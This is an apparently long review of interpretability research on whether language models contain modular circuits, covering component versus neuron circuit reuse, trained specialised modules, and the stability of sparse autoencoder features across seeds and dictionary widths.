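Llama adds dates and plain numbers with largely the same neurons, and Gemma has latents that fire both when it copies words and when it labels them. This sharing suggests, but does not show, that the models are modular, meaning that they consist of separate parts with separate jobs, as a computer program consists of functions. Tasks can share parts for several reasons, not all of which involve modules.

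### What modularity requires

A part of a model is a module if it meets three conditions:

- It matters for one function.
- Removing it leaves other functions intact.
- It does the same job when combined with different parts.

Researchers can test the first two conditions by ablating the part and measuring accuracy on many tasks. They can test the third by using the part, or its output, where the model wouldn't normally use it. Feucht and colleagues did this by copying a sum from an addition prompt into a question about months.

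A modular model could share a lot of machinery between tasks, because many tasks can need the same function. For example, many tasks require copying an earlier word. If a model had one module for copying, removing it would damage all of those tasks and leave the others intact.

The difficulty is that other kinds of model would show the same overlap. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same MLP block. There are at least three possible explanations:

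- The tasks share an algorithm, or one step of it.
- The block is general infrastructure that nearly every task needs. For example, it may turn tokens into a form that later layers can use.
- The block is too coarse a unit. It may use 50 of its 10,000 neurons for one task and a different 50 for the other. The tasks then overlap completely if researchers count blocks, and not at all if they count neurons.

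If the tasks share an algorithm, removing the block should spare tasks that don't use that algorithm. If the block is infrastructure, removing it should damage almost every task. If the unit is too coarse, the overlap should disappear when measured in smaller units. Comparing only two tasks can't distinguish a shared algorithm from infrastructure, because removing the block damages both tasks in either case.

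Two tasks may also share machinery because they require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds partial reuse of attention heads between a symbolic task and a version of it in ordinary language. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer, so the paper cautions that the heads might be shared because they process the answer, rather than because they weigh the evidence in the same way.

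A transformer's design also makes clean separation difficult. Because every attention head and MLP block writes to the residual stream, removing one changes the input to all the layers after it, including those that serve other functions. Two functions can still be separate if they write to directions that do not interfere, but there are no physical boundaries between them.

### Shared heads in GPT-2 Medium

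A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Early studies usually described one circuit for one task, which left open whether a model needs a new circuit for every task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model:

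- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a text such as "Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to" and must answer "Matthew".
- In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three objects with their colours and must give the colour of one of them.

They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt but lets the change reach only selected later parts of the model. This shows which heads affect the answer directly and which affect it through other heads.

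The two circuits have a similar structure. Some heads detect repeated words, such as the second "Robert" or the second mention of a pencil. Later, mover heads copy a word from the prompt to the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how the mover heads find the right word. In IOI, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, other heads pass on information about which object the question refers to.

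Of the 32 heads in at least one of the circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Four were only in the IOI circuit and three only in the Colored Objects circuit. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share about two.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether they could add the missing IOI heads to Colored Objects. GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of these questions correctly. It always chose one of the three colours in the list, but often the wrong one. The three inhibition heads were active but did not favour the wrong colours. A fourth head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to, was mostly inactive. When the researchers forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

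The high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. The fourth head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of the wrong colours. The result for the three inhibition heads is more informative. Forcing only their attention raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the repeated name in IOI. The two groups of heads therefore worked together in a task where they normally do not, which is good evidence for the third condition.

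Circuits for different tasks do not always overlap. Merullo and colleagues point to a circuit in GPT-2 Small for deciding whether one number is greater than another, which shares essentially no heads with that model's IOI circuit. However, they compared only attention heads, and including MLP blocks could have changed the result.

### Combining circuits for string edits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied recombination more directly. They trained a small transformer, with about 58 million parameters, to perform ten operations on strings, including copying, reversing, and "echo", which copies the string and repeats its last item.

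Each operation's circuit was found by training a mask over the individual numbers that the attention and MLP blocks output. The mask kept some of these numbers and replaced the rest with their averages. Training rewarded masks that reproduced the full model's output while keeping as few numbers as possible. On a scale where 1 means identical output, every circuit for an operation on a single string scored above 0.94 on its own task.

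Several circuits also worked on other tasks. The circuits for echo, repeating a string, and swapping its first and last items did well at plain copying, which makes sense because copying is a large part of each operation. Such comparisons can overstate how well a circuit performs on another task, though. Copying and echo give the same output except at the end, so a circuit that can only copy would get nearly all of an echo task right. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also computed scores using only the positions where the correct outputs of the two tasks differ.

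They also report that applying set operations to the circuits produced subnetworks that could account for more complex tasks than the original circuits did. This shows that a transformer can contain parts that researchers can recombine. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because this model learned only string edits, from a dataset whose designers made the edits build on one another.

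### How much overlap should we expect?

Researchers often compare circuits using the Jaccard index J, also called intersection over union. Llama-3.2-3B has 700 components if each attention head and each MLP block counts as one. Two random circuits of 70 components each would share 70 × 70/700 = 7 on average and have 133 in their union, so J would be about 7/133 ≈ 0.05. J would be about the same for two random circuits that each contain 10% of the components in any large model, because they would share about 1% of the components and their union would cover about 19%.

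As with the shared latents in the previous section, this baseline may be too low. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and only 28 MLP blocks, and each block is much larger than a head. Suppose that every circuit includes all 28 blocks and a random selection of 42 heads. Two circuits would then share the 28 blocks and about 42 × 42/672 ≈ 2.6 heads, so

J ≈ 30.6/109.4 ≈ 0.28

The overlap is more than five times the simple chance level, although the two tasks have nothing in common except that both need the MLP blocks.

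### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A consistent circuit has mostly the same parts from one example of a task to the next. A specific circuit matters more for its own task than other tasks' circuits do. Their study is especially useful here because it includes tasks that have little to do with each other:

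- Addition of two-digit numbers.
- Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)".
- IOI.
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects.
- The easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions.

The study used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. It divided each model into parts in two ways. At the component level, each attention head and each MLP block is one part, which gives 234 to 1,188 parts per model. At the neuron level, each MLP neuron is one part, which gives about 230,000 to 350,000 parts per model.

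#### How the study defines a circuit

For each task, Li and Subramani paired each of 1,000 examples with an altered prompt that had a different answer, such as another addition problem. Replacing every part's activation in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with two methods. The main one, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), takes the difference between a part's activations on the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability, averaged over several points between the prompts. The other method, relevance patching (RelP), uses the same difference but calculates the gradient with modified rules.

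The circuit Cᵢ for example i consists of the 10% of parts with the highest scores. The task circuit S contains the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example circuit that the task circuit covers:

Reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If each example circuit has 70 parts, and on average 56 of them are in the task circuit, reuse is 80%. If the example circuits were random, each part would appear in about a tenth of the circuits. Almost no part would appear in at least half of them, as the task circuit requires, so reuse would be close to zero.

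Parts can recur without mattering, so Li and Subramani set each task circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They also removed a random control set of the same size, which was meant to contain the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity compares the two:

Necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If removing the control reduces accuracy from 100% to 80%, and removing the circuit reduces it to 30%, necessity is 0.5.

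For specificity, they removed each task's circuit and tested all six tasks. The specificity gap for task A is

(drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without each other task's circuit)

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 40 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit harms addition just as much, on average, as removing the addition circuit.

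#### Results for components and neurons

The two levels gave almost opposite results:

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Mean necessity, RelP | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

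Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56, and even those for unrelated tasks such as addition and ARC overlapped heavily. Neuron circuits were task-specific, with an overlap of at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two ARC sets, which come from the same benchmark. However, the neuron circuits were not consistent.

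The recurring neurons are important even though reuse is low. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit for a single example has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has about 2,200. Removing the task circuit greatly reduced performance on most tasks. Reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every threshold from 1% to 30%, so the fixed threshold of 10% does not explain the low reuse.

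Neuron circuits still do not meet the second condition for modules. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all accuracy on addition, and 55% to 72% of accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC sets. Removing another task's neurons eliminated 26% to 31% of accuracy on these four tasks, on average. That loss is much smaller, but still large for circuits that barely overlap. This may be because a task's remaining neurons, which vary between examples, include some from other tasks' circuits.

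IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit did not change its accuracy. Boolean logic also had low necessity at both levels. This was expected for Gemma 2 2B, because its accuracy was already close to chance.

#### The addition exception

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani tested the parts of the component circuits that both tasks shared separately from the parts exclusive to one task. They used only components that appeared in every example circuit of a task. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task usually damaged the other tasks about as much as that task, and for Boolean logic, IOI and CopyColors it had little effect even on that task.

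By contrast, removing the parts exclusive to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This makes addition the best candidate for a module at the component level, although the 25% loss is still substantial. The result is also consistent with the small group of addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in another Llama model.

#### Do SAE latents do better?

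Neurons may be the wrong unit, because many respond to several unrelated properties. If SAE latents matched the model's own units more closely, a circuit made of latents might be both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer.

Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons. Component reuse was at least 91% on every task. Most of the latents' gain over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy, was 28.3% for latents and 29.7% for neurons. The one clear advantage of the latent circuits was their smaller size. They had a similar effect on accuracy with about 226 latents on average, a tenth of the number of neurons.

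Feature splitting could reduce reuse by replacing one latent that recurs with several that don't. To check, Li and Subramani repeated the measurement on three tasks with dictionaries four times as wide. Reuse stayed the same for IOI and CopyColors and fell slightly for addition. Splitting between these two widths therefore explains little of the inconsistency, but the smaller dictionary may already have split the relevant features. The dictionaries also left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The ablations did not alter this unexplained part, which could still carry information about the task.

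A circuit built from latents that recur across examples can leave out the latents that select the answer. In the IOI results, removing the 256 recurring latents left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed the top 10% of latents for each example separately, the correct name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring latents represent the template of the prompt, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

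### Objections to the study

The two methods for finding circuits often disagree. Their component circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani correctly reply that the contrast between components and neurons appears with both methods. That supports a conclusion about levels of description, but it doesn't establish which parts a task uses.

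RelP's results for components are also less uniform across models. The average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. The RelP component circuits had a necessity of only 0.11, which means that removing them did little more damage than removing random components. That left little damage that could be specific to a task.

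Another objection is that setting a part's output to zero could break the model in a way unrelated to the task, because later layers may never normally receive a zero from that part. Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over the altered prompts. The results hardly changed for components, where the EAP-IG gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points. For neurons, the gap rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

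This shows that the results don't depend on the value zero, but removing a large part of the model may still break it. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, and the one in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the 26. The model could do few tasks without these blocks, whatever value replaces them. If removing either of two circuits leaves the model almost useless, the gap will be close to zero even if each circuit also contains some specialised heads. The control sets can't correct for this, because hardly any MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to put in them.

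The high overlap in Gemma has the same cause. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26 ≈ 0.85. The Boolean logic and IOI circuits were identical in one of the Gemma models, but that model is very unlikely to solve both tasks with the same algorithm.

The separate test of exclusive parts partly addresses this objection, because it left the shared MLP blocks in place and still found specific effects only for addition. The general conclusion about components is therefore probably right, but the gap of 0.7 points makes the case look stronger than it is. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers.

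### What the shared components do

Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where all six task circuits found with EAP-IG share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and 3 are attention heads. They did not analyse the MLP blocks, but suggest that these store knowledge and convert tokens into a form that later layers can use.

The three heads behave quite differently. The layer 4 head directs 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that usually means a head is doing little. The layer 15 head directs 74% to the body of the prompt, concentrating on digits in addition, "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and names in IOI. The layer 9 head divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice tasks.

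The layer 15 head could be a general-purpose module that finds the relevant words in any prompt, but attention patterns alone do not establish this. Researchers would also need to show that the head passes on these words in each task, and that removing it does little harm when a task doesn't require finding relevant words.

Li and Subramani offer two explanations for the overlap, infrastructure and coarse units, and the neuron results support the second. If two tasks used an MLP block in the same way, they should rely on many of the same neurons, but their recurring neurons barely overlap. The evidence is incomplete, because those neurons make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The rest could include general-purpose neurons that are important in some examples of every task.

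They also question whether task circuits should be distinct. Training may favour operations that work in many situations, and a model that can retrieve and combine information in any context may generalise better. On this view, the shared parts deserve study in themselves. The view is reasonable, but a high overlap score doesn't support it over the alternatives, since coarse, crowded blocks would produce a high score just as reusable operations would.

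Their results from training are also inconclusive. In OLMo-2-1B, an open model with public checkpoints, component circuits were most consistent in the first 32 billion training tokens and became less consistent afterwards. One might expect the opposite if training steadily built general operations. However, the model performed near chance on most of the tasks until late in training, so the early circuits may have had little to do with solving them.

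### Training a network to have modules

Another approach is to train modules deliberately and examine them, as Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) did with image classifiers in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They distinguish structural modularity, in which neurons connect mainly to others in their own group, from usage-based modularity, in which different inputs use different groups.

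They divided a layer into four groups of neurons. For each image, the network kept only the group with the strongest activation and set the rest to zero. An extra term in the loss favoured a clear choice of group for each image and even use of the groups overall. No one assigned images to groups in advance, but similar classes, such as different breeds of dog, tended to use the same group.

This lowered accuracy on 100 classes of images by about one percentage point. The mutual information between an image's class and its group rose from 0.04 to 0.65. It is zero when the group gives no information about the class, and its maximum with four groups is about 1.39.

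To test whether the groups mattered, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most and then removed each group in turn. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary network, which they divided into blocks after training:

| Network and layer | Drop on the group's own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained groups, second layer | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 points |
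| Ordinary network, second layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Trained groups, third layer | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 points |
| Ordinary network, third layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |

In the second layer, the gap was almost the same as in the ordinary network, even though the groups carried far more information about the class. Arbitrary blocks can have a sizeable gap because each class is assigned to the block that responds to it most strongly. A positive gap is therefore weak evidence of modularity without a baseline such as the ordinary network. The training had a clear benefit in the third layer.

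Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same incentives but with all the groups active. These groups specialised too, but accuracy fell when only the chosen group remained, because the groups had come to depend on one another. All the parts of an ordinary language model are also trained together, so a part that responds to only one subject may not work alone.

#### Shared and specialised modules in language models

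In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) trained language models to have one shared module and one specialised module for each domain. They divided the weights into groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and assigned each group to the modules in adjustable proportions.

The assignment depends on the gradients, which show how each domain would change a group of weights. A group's score for the shared module is the average cosine between the gradients of every pair of domains. Its score for domain k's module is

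(length of k's gradient / total length of all domains' gradients) − (average cosine between k's gradient and the others)

Suppose a group's gradients in three domains have lengths of 8 for code, 1 for law and 1 for mathematics. If the gradients are perpendicular, the shared score is 0, the code score is 0.8 and the other two are 0.1, so training moves the group towards the code module. If all three gradients are instead identical, the shared score is 1 and each specialised score is 1/3 − 1 ≈ −0.67, so training moves the group towards the shared module.

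Meng and colleagues tested specialisation by removing each module and measuring how much the prediction loss increased in each domain. Their selective lesion score is the increase in the module's own domain minus the average increase in the others. It resembles Li and Subramani's specificity gap, but it removes one module and compares domains, whereas the specificity gap takes one task and compares circuits. The comparison method in the table uses the same training rule with fixed random assignments:

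| Model | Own domain | Other domains | Own domain, random assignments | Other domains, random assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The learned modules come much closer to meeting the first two conditions than anything Li and Subramani found in ordinary models. In Qwen3-32B, removing a module increased the loss about 28 times as much in its own domain as elsewhere. But the increase in its own domain was 0.166, which raises perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by only about 18%. The model keeps most of its ability in the domain, presumably because the shared module supports it too.

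The shared module also seems to help the others specialise. Without one, the smallest model gave fewer exactly correct answers (95.6% instead of 97.6%) and had a lower selective lesion score in all six domains, possibly because the specialised modules then have to hold general-purpose weights as well. Rossigneux and Haroun saw something similar in their image classifiers. Forcing a choice between groups in the first fully connected layer reduced accuracy, but doing so in later layers generally did not. They suggest that features in the first of these layers are still too general to divide up.

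These experiments show that a transformer can have both shared and specialised parts without losing accuracy, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such parts. Meng and colleagues trained with domain labels and tested the modules on the same domains, so the division into code, law and mathematics came from the researchers.

The smallest model also allows a rough check of whether a model combines its modules. Its six domains were artificial tasks, two of which combined simpler ones. One of these two required looking up values and then adding them. If the model solved this task with its lookup and addition modules, removing either should damage it. But removing a module raised loss outside its own domain by only 0.006 on average, over 30 pairs of modules and domains. Even if all of this damage fell on the four pairs where a combined task could use a simpler task's module, the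 increase would average only about 0.05 per pair, roughly a quarter of the effect in a module's own domain. Unless removing modules improved some of the other tasks, the model seems to have relied mainly on separate or shared weights for the combined tasks, rather than combining its specialised modules.

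## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

Li and Subramani built their latent circuits from one dictionary per layer. If a second dictionary trained on the same activations had different latents, the circuits would have different parts, and any list of generic and specialised features would change too. This should not happen if the features form a true basis, because a true basis has to be unique. In particular, the latents should not depend on the seed, a number that determines the SAE's random initial weights.

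### Matching two dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They compared pairs of dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity.

They ran the algorithm twice, first on the encoder rows and then on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. For example, a latent whose encoder row matches latent 12 and whose decoder direction matches latent 40 is not shared, even if both cosines are 0.9.

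For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared across separately trained dictionaries. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, 42% were shared. The Pythia cosine similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones, so the division into shared and unshared latents is less arbitrary than a fixed threshold might suggest.

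Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more Pythia SAEs, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each other dictionary, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear far more reliably than others.

The latents without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other dictionary, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. A single training run can therefore miss an interpretable latent.

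The overlap between separately trained SAEs depended heavily on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries found that over 90% of latents were shared. Among TopK SAEs for Pythia, overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents fired per token, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between separately trained SAEs to the many local optima of the loss function, where training can settle.

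According to the Gemma Scope team, the whole collection started from one seed, so agreement between its dictionaries is weak evidence that SAEs find unique features.

### How often does a latent reappear?

With many dictionaries, researchers can estimate a reappearance probability for each latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 fire per token. They took one dictionary as the reference and checked each of its latents against the other 95. A latent reappeared in another dictionary if any decoder direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Its stability is

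p = (number of dictionaries where it reappeared) / 95

A latent that reappears in 76 of the 95 has a stability of 0.8.

The mean stability was about 0.75, but few latents were close to the mean. Roughly half were stable (p ≥ 0.95), and 8% to 10% were unstable (p ≤ 0.05). Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE on the same layer. In the table, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs must reconstruct the activation well with several different numbers of active latents:

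| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The more stable SAE types reconstructed the activations less well. Similarly, reducing the number of active latents in TopK SAEs from 80 to 32 lowered the share of unstable latents from 11.8% to 5.3%, but also lowered the variance explained from 90.2% to 86.2%.

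#### Comparing 30% with 0.75

The mean of p over all latents equals the average share of latents that reappear in another run. A mean of 0.75 therefore corresponds to 75% of latents, which seems to contradict the 30% for Llama. But the two studies differ in several ways:

- Paulo and Belrose required the encoder rows to match as well as the decoder directions, which can only lower the share.
- They paired latents one to one, while Gerasimov and colleagues accepted any close latent. This probably matters little, because each group tried the other's approach and found almost the same matches.
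- The Llama dictionary was about eight times as wide and came from a much larger model.
- The Llama SAEs reconstructed the output of an MLP block, and the GPT-2 SAEs reconstructed the residual stream.

Even the effect of width alone is hard to predict. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. So neither 30% nor 75% holds for SAEs in general, and the gap between them can't be attributed to the choice of model.

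### Are the stable latents the generic ones?

In the main GPT-2 experiment, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. A language model wrote explanations for both kinds of latent. Among the explanations that predicted firing reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of those for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tro" or "wr", and typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". In a small test of 100 latents, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

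Stable latents also contributed more to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable latents from it and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Based on average frequencies, the unstable set fired about 1.6 times as often in total (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, compared with 0.44). Yet removing it had only a small effect on the variance explained and the model's next-token predictions, while removing the stable set did much more damage. The instability may be partly because training only weakly favours learning a latent that hardly reduces the reconstruction error, so separate runs don't always learn the same one.

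These results suggest that broad latents are more reproducible than narrow ones, but the connection is loose. Firing frequency is a poor measure of breadth, as explained earlier, and none of these studies measured how widely the latents fire across domains. A latent for "Tro" is rare, but it could fire on Trojan horses, Trotsky and tropical storms, which belong to different domains. One of the stable latents fires on words for storage containers, such as "tank" and "gallons", which is a fairly narrow subject. Both the stable and unstable latents included some with low token entropy and some with high.

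The pattern in Pythia was also less regular. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents tended to have no counterpart in other runs, but many other latents with no counterpart fired more often than latents that had one in every run. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that latents for rare spelling patterns are often unstable across runs. It doesn't settle whether a latent for a specialised subject, such as contract law, is less reproducible than a generic one that fires equally often.

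### Different directions in the same subspace

An unstable latent may be an artefact of one run. Alternatively, every run may find the same region of activation space but divide it into different directions. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose that one dictionary has the three latents

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

The latents within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the largest cosine between a latent in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so under the matching rule the dictionaries would have no features in common.

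Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that unstable latents in GPT-2 tend to occupy the same region in every run. They trained a simple classifier on one dictionary to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on other dictionaries. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted for most of what the corresponding directions did in other runs.

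This region is still large. The effective rank of a set of vectors estimates how many dimensions the set uses, and it is lower if the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. For unstable latents it was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length, so two such subspaces would overlap a lot by chance. The classifier is therefore the more convincing evidence of a shared region.

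Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features. Of these, 80 had directions spread over 32 dimensions, and the other 20 were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs found the region those features shared. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

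### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

Training dictionaries of the same size from different seeds tests whether their features are unique. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes to test completeness and irreducibility. They trained eight ReLU SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. In two of their dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other, so uniqueness across seeds was not the main problem.

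A method called stitching inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the error should fall. If the smaller dictionary already represents that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and the error should rise. For example, suppose the smaller dictionary correctly reconstructs part of the activation as 3d, where d is a unit vector. Inserting another latent that also contributes 3d makes the total 6d, which adds a squared error of 9.

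Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, adding a latent that scored below 0.7 to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error. They called these novel latents and the rest reconstruction latents, which they swapped in for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary instead of adding them.

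Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. Adding all of these to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, and the larger dictionary's error rose by half as much.

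Small dictionaries therefore miss some information that larger ones capture, as well as dividing the shared information more coarsely. The experiments do not show that any larger dictionary is complete, because the error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Leask and colleagues repeated the stitching with two Gemma Scope dictionaries and again found novel latents, although they had to lower the cosine threshold to 0.4.

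### Breaking latents into parts

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that each was a combination of them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a "blue square" latent that replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square". As with French legal text, the sparsity penalty favours the combination.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

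The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. To test whether such descriptions were informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

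The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary dictionary of about that size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Sums of latents from a small dictionary can therefore approximate many latents in the large one.

This is good evidence against treating every latent as irreducible, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein that no sum of general properties provides. Shared directions may also reflect similarity instead of composition. A model could have an irreducible Einstein feature that points partly in the same direction as its features for other scientists, because similar features are useful in similar contexts.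 The meta-SAE also has its own width and sparsity settings, so its meta-latents are no more likely to be irreducible than the latents it breaks down.

The meta-latent for a capital E may appear because the Einstein latent absorbed some of the "starts with E" direction, as the latent for "short" absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction in the first-letter experiments. If so, this part of the breakdown reflects how the SAE was trained and is not part of the model's concept of Einstein.

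Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying dictionaries of several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. When they tested how well a single latent could detect a concept, the best width depended on the dataset. They suggest that researchers who need canonical units look for other methods, since training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce them.

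### SAEs on random models

A latent can be interpretable without showing anything about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often had explanation scores similar to those for trained models. The random models included Pythia models before any training and trained ones in which each weight matrix was replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

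Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the high scores. Text has a sparse structure, since any particular word or subject is rare, and a random network may largely preserve it. Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. In most of the random models, a given word has the same starting vector each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. An explanation such as "fires on the word *often*" would then be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network has learned.

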